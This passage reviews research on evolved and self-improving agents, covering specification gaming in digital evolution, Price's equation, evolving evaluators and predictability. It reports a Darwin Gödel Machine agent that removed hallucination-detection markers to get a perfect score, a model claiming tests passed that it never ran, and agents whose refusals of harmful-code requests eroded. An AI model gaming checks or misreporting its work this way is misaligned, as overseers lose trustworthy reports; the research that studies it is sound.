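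People fix the fitness function and the stopping point in every row. The rows differ most in variation, where hyperagents have the most freedom. The first meta agent received a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of its codebase, along with the location of earlier results and the number of iterations left. Zhang and colleagues still kept the scoring and the task data out of its reach. They let hyperagents change how parents were selected only in a preliminary experiment. They point out that every working system has fixed limits, such as its hardware and objective.

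An entry such as "engineer's formula" can conceal an important decision. In the hyperagent experiments, an agent's weight in the draw for parents was

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−*λ*(*a* − *m*))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *a* is the agent's score, *m* is the average score of the three best agents, *n* is the number of working children the agent already has, and *λ* sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. Suppose that *m* is 0.5. With *λ* at 10, the value Zhang and colleagues used, an agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, and an agent that scores 0.3 and has no children gets 0.12. The draw is about equally likely to pick either. With *λ* at 1, the weaker agent's weight would be 0.45, and the draw would pick it four and a half times as often as the stronger one. Nobody decided which of these two lineages should continue, but whoever chose *λ* set the odds.

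### Thompson's circuit

An engineer's list of building blocks for program trees is normally complete, because the computer runs only the operations on the list, but physical parts also have properties that nobody listed. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit on a real chip called a field-programmable gate array, which is a grid of small logic cells. Loading new settings onto the chip changes what each cell computes and which neighbours it connects to.

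The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock or external components such as capacitors, but Thompson supplied neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, which is tens of thousands of times shorter than one cycle of the 10 kHz wave, and many people thought the task was impossible.

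Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate, with 18 bits for each of the 100 cells, and the population held 50 candidates. To score one, the computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The fitness was

*F* = |*k*₁*A* − *k*₂*B*| / 10,

where *A* is the total for the 1 kHz bursts and *B* is the total for the 10 kHz bursts. Thompson adjusted the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. Without this adjustment, small measurement effects gave such useless circuits a score that the search could not get past. His earlier experiments had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, and they failed, because that measure gave no credit for small improvements.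 Thompson put a good deal of engineering into the score and none into the wiring.

The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 volts for both tones. By generation 220 the best one was copying its input, and by generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, although rare spikes persisted until about generation 4,100. The formula did not specify which tone should produce 5 volts, and partway through the run the best circuits switched from one to the other. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on a different project.

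To find out which of the circuit's 100 cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that fixed the output of one randomly chosen cell after another at a constant value and kept each change that did no harm. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of these in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing another, in the bottom right, severely damaged performance, even though its output was not connected to any other cell. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

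The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip had been within 5 degrees of about 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone was no longer steady. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone became unsteady.

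Thompson then loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson and Layzell (1999) report in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* that the circuit also performed worse on a different chip of the same model. It had adapted to the piece of silicon on which it evolved, though it did not stop working entirely elsewhere.

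Thompson and Layzell also tried to explain how the circuit worked. They found that it responds to the length of a single high pulse in the input. During the pulse, the logic settles within about 20 nanoseconds, and they could detect no activity for the rest of the pulse. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output is correct for its length. Some trace of the length must therefore persist in the silicon. Thompson and Layzell guessed that a stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges, but they could not confirm it. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips worked.

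They did work out how the rest of the circuit turns this trace into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie along the paths of timing-critical signals and probably adjust that timing slightly. They also established that the whole circuit resets during the high half of each input wave, so it is very unlikely to start malfunctioning after long use. An engineer deciding whether to use the circuit might care more about this than about the missing explanation, so a partial understanding of a design can be enough for some purposes.

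### The evolved radio

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a search that found a building block outside the circuit. Layzell was evolving oscillators, circuits that produce a regular wave, from ten transistors joined by programmable switches. The circuits were meant to oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors. Transistors rarely start oscillating by chance, so Layzell's fitness function also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise, to give the search a starting point.

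Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The experimenters had not listed the computers or the printed circuit board as components, but the board's tracks served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a very high resistance.

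Layzell also found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to ground. Others stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Once reloaded, they worked whether or not the iron was plugged in, as long as the computer set the switches in the original order.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer would have had to decide in advance which outside influences could reach the circuit and would have had no reason to include the computers. Engineers can prevent such surprises by restricting how the parts may interact. This also makes the circuits easier to understand, but it rules out unconventional designs, some of which might be useful.

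### Whether evolved designs are especially opaque

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a bank whose software recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The software does not receive the applicants' race, but approvals of black applicants keep falling. They argue that it may be nearly impossible to find out why if the software is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution. With a decision tree, an auditor might discover that the software uses applicants' past and present addresses, which can stand in for race. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) describes a chart of methods, including genetic algorithms and neural networks, on which those that work on the widest variety of problems tend to be the least transparent.

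The mortgage example compares a decision tree, which is a form a finished program can take, with evolution, which is a way of searching for programs, including decision trees. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) reports that Custode and Iacca have evolved such trees for agents. If evolution had produced the bank's decision tree, the auditor could still read it and find the addresses.

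There is a better argument that evolved designs are especially opaque. Thompson points out that human engineers divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and combine them in layers, because otherwise they could not work out what the whole would do. An evolutionary search only has to measure what the whole does, so the parts need not be separate. This is a good reason to expect evolved designs to be harder to understand than hand-written ones. However, gradient training does not need separate parts either, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves group neural networks with evolved programs.

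How easily people can read a system often depends more on its size than on whether it was evolved or trained. Floreano and Mondada's evolved robot controller had about twenty weights, while a gradient-trained language model has billions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evolved harness is ordinary program text, which is easier to read than the frozen, gradient-trained model that runs inside it.

The search method may still affect a network's internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks trained conventionally, with gradients, to networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Each picture was produced by a small network that NEAT modified. The two kinds of network had radically different internal workings. The comparison covers only a toy domain, and the paper does not argue that Picbreeder's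 search method is better, but its result is evidence against assuming that an evolved network must be more tangled than a trained one.

### Readable agents and their performance

Engineers can set up the search to produce readable designs. Shahnazari and colleagues evolved agents that were ordered lists of rules. Each rule compares one or more sensor readings with thresholds and names an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose conditions are all true. On a task such as balancing a pole on a cart, a rule might push the cart to the right when the pole's angle exceeds some value. The fitness function subtracts a penalty for complexity, and the user can set the number of rules in advance. These agents performed about as well as deep reinforcement learning on three standard tasks, though all three were small, with at most six sensor readings.

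Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, had a language model write and revise programs for landing a simulated spacecraft. They compared the best evolved program with a neural network trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, after about a million simulated steps each:

| | Evolved program | PPO network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 59 lines | About 10,000 weights |
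| Average reward | 144 | 214 |
| Successful landings | 70% | 60% |

A landing counted as successful if it earned at least 200 points. If both figures for the evolved program come from the same landings, its failures averaged no more than about 12 points, far below that threshold. The evolved program's higher success rate is weak evidence, because Guo and colleagues scored programs on only ten landings at a time. If the final figures come from samples of that size, the success rates differ by only one landing.

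The program's advantage in readability is clearer. It divides the descent into three phases by altitude. High up, it brakes if the craft is falling too fast and corrects any tilt. Lower down, it also corrects sideways drift. In the simplified version that Guo and colleagues print, the last phase brakes and adjusts the position but never checks the tilt. The full program has extra rules for rotation and leg contact, which may make up for this. A reader can still see within a minute what to check, which isn't possible with ten thousand weights. But the lander is unsafe, because it fails three times in ten.

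*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports performance comparable to PPO's on the same landing task and on an image-based car-racing game. The researchers gave the language model pictures of how each program behaved so that it could identify why a program had failed. The model also wrote a short explanation of each program's strategy. These explanations help readers, but they describe the intended strategy, and the code may do something else. Hu and colleagues did not compare their method with genetic programming, because they would have had to design a suitable language by hand for each task. A language model can write Python, so engineers no longer have to choose between a narrow language that suits the search and a general one that people already read.

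The amount of performance lost by making an agent readable varies from task to task. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compared several forms of agent using substitute measures of how easy they are to interpret. A tree gave the best balance between readability and performance on the video game Pong, while a small neural network did so on the lunar lander task. Sometimes a readable agent may lose no performance. In *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a network to adjust the settings of an evolutionary algorithm, studied its choices, and wrote a readable rule by hand. The rule outperformed all the existing methods they compared it with, on problems with up to 40,000 variables.

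A readable agent can still surprise the person who evolved it. In *Cognitive Functions of an Intelligent Agent in the Context of Problem Solving*, Goerz (2024) evolved behaviour trees, which are branching plans made of conditions and actions, first for Pac-Man and then for a simulated forklift. Goerz wrote all the conditions and actions by hand. One action sent Pac-Man towards the nearest large pill, but a fault could leave it moving back and forth between two squares forever. A small evolved tree broke this loop by making Pac-Man stand still whenever either of two conditions was true. The tree had no action for avoiding ghosts, yet it scored well and survived for many generations.

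Goerz could explain this by reading the tree alongside the fitness function, which added points for every moment Pac-Man stayed alive and subtracted them for large trees. A motionless Pac-Man kept earning points until the ghosts arrived, and leaving out the actions for avoiding them kept the tree small. Over 1,000 games, the best evolved trees averaged between 2,063 and 2,139 points, compared with 1,657 for Goerz's hand-made tree, which did avoid ghosts. Goerz concluded that safety should be built into every action so that evolution cannot leave it out.

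## When the score and the intention come apart

Goerz's motionless Pac-Man is a mild case of specification gaming, scoring well on the fitness function without doing what the engineer wanted. The search worked correctly, since selection acts on scores, and scores contain no information about why the engineer chose that fitness function.

### How an unwanted trait spreads

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found an equation around 1970 that makes this exact. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a form equivalent to

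Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

- *z* is the amount of some trait in a parent, such as its height. *z̄* is the average over all parents, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average from parents to offspring.
- *w* is a parent's relative fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the average number.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait: the average of *w* × *z*, minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. This term is the effect of selection.
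- Δ*z* is the difference between a parent's offspring and the parent itself. E(*w*Δ*z*) averages this difference over the parents, counting each in proportion to its fitness. This term is the effect of transmission, which includes mutation.

A parent with fitness *w* has *w* times as many offspring as the average parent, and those offspring have the trait value *z* + Δ*z*. The offspring's average trait value is therefore E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Subtracting the parents' average, *z̄*, leaves E(*wz*) − *z̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*). Because *w* averages 1, E(*wz*) − *z̄* is the covariance of *w* and *z*.

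Suppose an engineer wants simulated creatures to walk, and scores them on their average speed. The first generation has four creatures, and each has a number of children equal to its score.

| Creature | Height | Steps taken | Score and number of children | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Creature D is a tall tower that never takes a step. It topples at the start of the test, and the fall gives it the highest speed of the four. Height and steps both average 2.

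If children copy their parents exactly, Δ*z* is zero and the whole change equals Cov(*w*, *z*), which is the form *The Price Equation Program* gives for traits whose values do not change. For height, the average of *w* × *z* is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 8)/4 = 2.625, so average height rises by 0.625. For steps, it is (4 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.5, so the average number of steps falls by 0.5. The average score rises from 2 to 2.75. An engineer who watched only the scores would think the run was going well, even though walking was disappearing from the population.

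The covariance also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating fitness to the trait. In the example, the variance of height is 1.5 and the slope is about 0.42. The engineer can therefore stop selection for height either by giving every creature the same height or by changing the score so that tall creatures no longer do better.

Price's equation has limits as an explanation. It is true by definition, and Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that the equation is valuable because it defines selection, but agrees that it does not predict what a population will do. It can't be used to predict whether a creature like D will ever appear. It also doesn't distinguish traits that cause success from traits that happen to accompany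 them. If D also happened to be blue, for example, blueness would spread as fast as toppling.

### Creatures that fell over

The toppling tower is based on a real case. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for stories of surprising results on mailing lists for researchers who evolve things on computers. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, and the people who sent those in became co-authors.

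In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints, in a simulated world with gravity and friction. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

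Fixing one flaw in a score can introduce another. Peter Krcah, working with a different simulator, bred creatures to jump and first scored them on the greatest height that their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that did not move. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had started lowest. Some of the next creatures, which had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, scored nearly ten times better. Each kicked the foot of its pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung high into the air without a jump.

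GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty software, and its fitness function counts the tests that each version passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. In Price's terms, every *w* is then 1, so no trait covaries with fitness and selection stops.

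Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, become robust to harmful mutations. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. To keep this advantage out of the experiment, Ofria had the system measure each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and delete any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, which Lehman and colleagues describe as "playing dead".

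Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the normal one. This slowed the rise in copying rates but did not stop it, because organisms evolved that performed the tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Selecting against a trait in a test favours both organisms that lack the trait and organisms that merely don't show it there, and Ofria's first test could not distinguish between them.

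Other cases in the collection exploited the scoring rule, the test data or a fault in the software:

| Task | What scored well |
|---|---|
| Learn which items are food and which are poison | Networks that ignored most of their senses and alternated between eating and not eating, because food and poison always came in turn |
| Bring a landing aircraft to a gentle stop | A braking force so large that the simulator could not store the number and treated it as zero |
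| Find a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | All the atoms at the same point in space |
| Win at five-in-a-row on an endless board | A move so far away that the opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed |

Loopholes turn up often partly because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, exploiting a flaw in the measure is often simpler than doing the task. Falling over requires only a tall body, whereas walking requires limbs and a controller that suit each other. Ease of discovery also shaped a legitimate result in the collection, in which Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They expected the textbook design, which steers gently from side to side, but many robots approached the light by spinning. They found that a very large share of the possible genotypes produced spinning, while few had the delicate balance that the textbook design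 needed. A search that varies genotypes at random is more likely to first find a behaviour that many genotypes produce, whether or not the engineer would approve of it.

### What the anecdotes cannot measure

None of this shows how often evolved systems game their scores. People who had seen nothing surprising had no reason to answer the call, and Lehman and colleagues then selected what they called the "greatest hits". Nobody counted the experiments that produced the stories, so the ninety stories could have come from a few hundred experiments or from a hundred thousand.

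Ordinary research papers probably make gaming look rarer than it is, because researchers who discover that their creatures are falling over usually correct the score, run the experiment again and publish the second result. The collection probably has the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common kind of surprise in the field. That opinion is informed, but it doesn't establish how many experiments contain such a mismatch. They suggest surveying practitioners to find out.

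The collection does give good support to the weaker claim that gaming isn't limited to one kind of candidate or one careless laboratory. Its stories are first-hand and cover robots, repaired software, physical chemistry and self-copying programs. Experienced researchers did not always foresee the gaming. Lehman and colleagues think practitioners' intuitions improve with experience, but even they still sometimes get comical results when they start on a new simulation.

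### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Most of these exploits came from random changes. A language model that proposes edits draws on knowledge of how software tests work, which could help it avoid loopholes or find them. Zhang and colleagues, whose Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved better coding agents, ran a further experiment in which this knowledge mattered.

When its input grew very long, the foundation model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, the model wrote that six tests had passed when it had not run any. In the experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to evolve a harness that prevented these hallucinations.

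The harness detected hallucinated tool calls by inserting special markers into its log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three coding tasks. On each task, it earned one point if the log had no hallucinations, and only then could it earn a second point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2. The agents could not see the checking code while they edited themselves.

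In a run of 150 iterations, the best honest solution scored 1.67. Its ancestors first improved the records of tool use. Later versions tried several fixes for false reports of tool use, such as deleting a reported tool call from the model's text when no tool had run. This stops a false result from misleading later steps, though the model may still produce one.

Another agent reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. The second removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, and recorded tool use in a different format. The model could still hallucinate, but the check could no longer detect it. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking.

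Hiding the scoring code and keeping it intact was not enough, because the evidence it relied on came from code that the agent could rewrite. GenProg's deleted answer files show the same weakness. In both cases, it would help to keep whatever the score depends on where the candidates cannot change it.

It is hard to tell whether the model meant to defeat the check. A comment in the new code describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which reads like routine tidying. Either way, an experimenter who selected the highest-scoring agent without reading its code would have chosen the one that defeated the check.

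Zhang and colleagues also found that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the checking code. They don't quantify the difference, and their detailed account covers a single run, so the experiment shows that this kind of gaming can happen but not how often. Hiding the checking code also gives an agent less information for repairing a fault, because it can't see how the fault is measured.

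### When safety is not part of the score

An agent can also lose a desirable trait that the score doesn't measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises its past attempts at tasks into general strategies and consults them later. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, and collected strategies over three rounds of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers tested it before and after these rounds on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests to write harmful software.

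The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the harmful requests before it had collected any strategies, and 54.4 per cent afterwards. It successfully produced harmful code for 0.6 per cent of requests before and 20.6 per cent afterwards. In the remaining quarter of cases after it had collected strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded.

This experiment used accumulated memory rather than genetic programming. The researchers placed the collected strategies in the model's prompt and did not change its weights. The result is relevant to evolved agents because a harness also consists partly of prompts and stored notes, and because the coding benchmark gave no credit for refusing a harmful request. Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on its past experience without enough reflection. The comparison cannot confirm this, because any long prompt about completing coding tasks might have had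 the same effect. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and to decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9 per cent and reduced successful attacks to 13.1 per cent, but both rates were still far from their original levels.

A second experiment in the study is closer to breeding. It used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, the sequences of steps in which an agent calls its model, and keeps those that do well on a benchmark. After 20 rounds of search on coding exercises, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests had fallen from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the success rate of attacks had risen from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

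The winning workflow looked harmless: it asked the model for three separate solutions and then had the model combine them or choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that this last step tended to select the more detailed answer, and a detailed answer to a harmful request is usually a more harmful one. If each attempt has a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do, it will refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8 per cent, of the time, which is close to the observed 5.6 per cent. The agreement may be partly luck, because three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent. The calculation still shows how a sensible way to get more correct programs can remove most refusals as a side effect.

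The study also includes a case of specification gaming in the strict sense. In a customer service simulation, an agent stored past conversations along with the customers' ratings. It behaved acceptably for 50 rounds. Within the next ten, it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to offer refunds freely, and its rate of unsafe responses jumped. The ratings were supposed to measure good service, but refunds also raised them.

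Shao and colleagues tested seven leading models with 40 sets of stored experiences in sales, service, medicine and finance. Without these experiences, the models did nothing unsafe. With them, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best past ratings against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60 per cent of cases. The researchers wrote the experiences by hand, so the figure shows how strongly a misleading record can influence an agent, but not how often agents would accumulate such a record in real use.

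### Evaluators that evolve too

One response to a flawed score is to improve the score during the search. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, do this by evolving the evaluators along with the agents. The name comes from a hypothesis of the biologist Leigh Van Valen, that each species must keep adapting because its competitors are evolving too. The search combines the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents with hyperagents' ability to edit the editor, and adds a procedure for replacing evaluators:

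1. Every entry in the archive is a workspace that contains agents for the task, evaluators that grade their work, and a meta-agent that can edit all of them.
2. The program divides the search into epochs. During an epoch it freezes one evaluator, which grades all the agents, so the grades are comparable.
3. The search meanwhile produces rival evaluators. The program tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples for which people or software tests have supplied the right answers.
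4. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best record on the anchor takes over. In a tie, the current one stays.
5. After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the scores that came from fixed benchmarks.

The program uses an evaluator's successes and failures to calculate a cautious score, a value that the evaluator's true success rate has only a 5 per cent chance of falling below. An evaluator that was right on 8 out of 10 examples scores about 0.53, while one that was right on 70 out of 100 scores about 0.62 and wins despite its lower raw success rate. This makes a lucky evaluator with few tests less likely to take over.

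After erasing scores, the program may have to grade old work again. Iacob and colleagues limit this regrading by making each search epoch end after about twice as many evaluations as the previous one. Even if the program regraded all the earlier work at every replacement, the total would be at most about twice the number of evaluations in the search.

The problem this procedure is meant to solve appeared in a test where the task was to write scientific papers and the reviewer never changed. By the end of the search, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers that the program used to measure the writer's progress, although it agreed with human decisions on the anchor papers only 78 per cent of the time. Its verdicts could then no longer help the search distinguish a better writer from a worse one.

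### How much the evolving evaluators helped

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, Iacob and colleagues evolved a code reviewer alongside the coder. The final coder, running on GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, solved 23 of the 28 tasks kept aside for the final test (82.1 per cent). A similar search without an evolving reviewer produced a coder that solved 21 (75.0 per cent). A difference of two tasks between two runs could easily be chance.

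There is also reason to doubt that the reviewer's grades caused the difference. The search replaced the code reviewer 11 times, but only three times before the winning coder appeared. Iacob and colleagues checked every reviewer's verdicts against the software tests and found that all but the last accepted nearly all code, working or not, which gave the search almost no information. The last reviewer accepted 35.0 per cent of the working code and 20.8 per cent of the failing code, so it told the two apart better but rejected most of the working code. The coder may have benefited in another way, since 83 per cent of the accepted changes to the code affected both roles or parts that they shared.

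The evolving evaluators had a clearer effect on paper reviewing. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators accepted 45 per cent of a set of human-written papers, of which human reviewers had accepted half. It accepted between 64 and 86 per cent of papers by the evolved AI writers. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and gave new reviewers credit for rejecting them. Half of a new reviewer's score came from its accuracy on human-written papers that people had accepted, a quarter from its accuracy on those people had rejected, and a quarter from the share of the collected AI papers it rejected.

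The resulting reviewer accepted 32 per cent of the human papers and 29 to 31 per cent of those by the writers from the same search. It agreed with the human decisions 80 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the more lenient reviewer.

Equal acceptance rates would show that the bias had gone only if the two sets of papers were equally good, which is unknown because no human experts graded the AI papers. The new score treats every AI paper as deserving rejection. A reviewer could therefore raise its score by recognising AI writing and marking it down whatever the paper's merits, which would be specification gaming.

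### What the anchor leaves unprotected

The anchor keeps the evaluators from drifting towards whatever their own agents produce. Iacob and colleagues prove a modest guarantee that a replacement can lower an evaluator's accuracy on the anchor by at most 2*η*, provided the program's estimates of the evaluators' accuracy on it are never off by more than *η*. With an *η* of 3 percentage points, for example, a replacement could lower accuracy by at most 6 points.

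The guarantee covers only the kinds of examples in the anchor. A writer's evolved papers are far from a random sample, because selection keeps those the current reviewer accepts, including any it accepts by mistake. A reviewer that is right about 95 per cent of human papers could be wrong about most of the papers it sees late in a search. The human papers in the anchor could not correct the reviewers' leniency towards AI writing, so Iacob and colleagues had to add the collection of AI papers.

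The labels also limit what an evaluator can learn. Conference decisions and human grades contain errors, and an evaluator that matches them closely will reproduce those errors. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that even a good anchor confines them to its own standard, so improving beyond that standard requires another objective.

The anchor does not protect traits that it does not measure. On DeepSWE, software tests determine whether the coder succeeded, and the reviewer's anchor consists of code that passed or failed such tests. Neither measures whether the coder should have accepted the task, so a lineage that stopped refusing harmful requests, as Shao and colleagues' coding agent often did, would lose no points on either.

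## Four senses in which an evolved agent may be unpredictable

How predictable an evolved agent is depends on the question. An engineer may want to know:

1. whether a second run would produce the same design;
2. whether a good score will hold on new tests;
3. whether the agent will behave well in conditions it did not meet during evolution;
4. whether anyone can prove that it has a given property for every possible input.

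The same agent can be predictable in one of these senses and unpredictable in another. The small ant program IF-FOOD-AHEAD(MOVE, RIGHT) came from a lucky choice of crossover points, so another run might well not have produced it. Yet it is easy to prove that this ant never steps onto an empty square, because its only MOVE runs only when food is ahead.

### Will a second run produce the same design?

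A computer usually generates its random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. If an engineer repeats a run with the same seed, code and settings, many systems will produce exactly the same design. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) used this to run 1,000 searches without detailed records, then repeat the successful ones exactly and save every generation. The result of a run with a different seed is harder to predict.

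In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied this with digital organisms, the self-copying programs that Ofria also used in the "playing dead" experiment. Organisms ran faster if they performed logic functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest function, EQU, marks the positions where two strings agree. Of 50 populations that started from the same ancestor under the same conditions, 23 evolved EQU.

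EQU evolved repeatedly, but through different mechanisms. The successful lineages took between 51 and 721 mutational steps to evolve it. When Lenski and colleagues disabled instructions one at a time, they found that EQU depended on at least 17 instructions in one organism and 43 in another. None of the eight simpler functions was an essential stepping stone, since each was missing from at least one of the parents whose offspring first performed EQU.

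Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, found a similar pattern in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A language model edited the warriors, and each round of the search evolved a new warrior to beat those from earlier rounds. Across 96 independent runs, the warriors' results against human-written opponents became more alike over successive rounds, while their source code stayed as varied. The convergence was weak and visible only in statistics over many runs. An engineer who has inspected one run's design therefore can't assume that the next run's works the same way, even if the two perform alike.

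### Replaying a run from the middle

Biologists can freeze samples of evolving bacteria, revive them later and let them evolve again. Researchers can do the same with saved populations of programs, restarting one many times from the same point with a new random seed each time. The share of restarts that reach a given outcome estimates how likely that outcome was at that point.

*Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms* (Ferguson and Ofria, 2023) used this method on organisms that had to follow a path. The signals for left and right turns differed from one organism to the next, so the best strategy was to learn them. Only 16 of 200 populations evolved learning. In 140, the organisms always got one kind of turn right and the other wrong, then backed up and corrected the mistake.

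Ferguson and Ofria then restarted evolution from successive ancestors in four lineages that had evolved learning, with 50 restarts per ancestor. In one lineage, a single step raised the chance of evolving learning by 64 percentage points, although the mutation immediately made the organism worse. The most important step in each of the other three raised the chance by at least 36 points. Two of these steps had no immediate effect on fitness and one was beneficial. An observer couldn't have picked out these steps from the scores alone as they happened. The 64-point jump is too large to be noise, but small changes in the results may be, because a percentage based on 50 restarts can easily be off by 7 points.

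Ferguson and Lalejini found similar jumps in genetic programming. Their programs had to classify a number as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. Only 3 of the 1,000 runs succeeded, and 529 stopped improving at a score of exactly 75 per cent. In one successful run, the chance of success rose from 1 to 40 per cent in a single generation while the best score stayed at 75 per cent. In another, the best score rose past 75 per cent without any increase in the chance of success. The current score can therefore be a poor predictor of a run's outcome, which is also why the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates agents by their descendants.

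### What theory can forecast

A schema theorem predicts how common a pattern in the candidates' code will be in the next generation. A schema is a template with gaps, such as IF-FOOD-AHEAD(MOVE, =), where = stands for any single function or terminal. If programs breed in proportion to their scores, then

E[*m*ₜ₊₁] ≥ *m*ₜ × (*f*/*f̄*) × (1 − *d*).

Here *m*ₜ is the number of programs that match the template in generation *t*, *f* is their average score, *f̄* is the average score of the whole population, and *d* is the chance that crossover or mutation destroys a match. The left side is the expected number of matches in the next generation. It may exceed the right side because crossover and mutation can also create new matches.

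Suppose 50 programs match a template, they score 20 per cent above average, and variation breaks 30 per cent of matches. The theorem guarantees an expected count of at least 50 × 1.2 × 0.7 = 42 matches in the next generation, so even a template with above-average scores may become rarer. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) credits Poli and Langdon with the first non-trivial theorem of this kind for genetic programming, in 1997. It also reports that theorists have used such reasoning to question whether genetic programming builds good programs from good pieces. The theorem covers only one generation at a time and requires the current population's scores, so it can't predict the final design.

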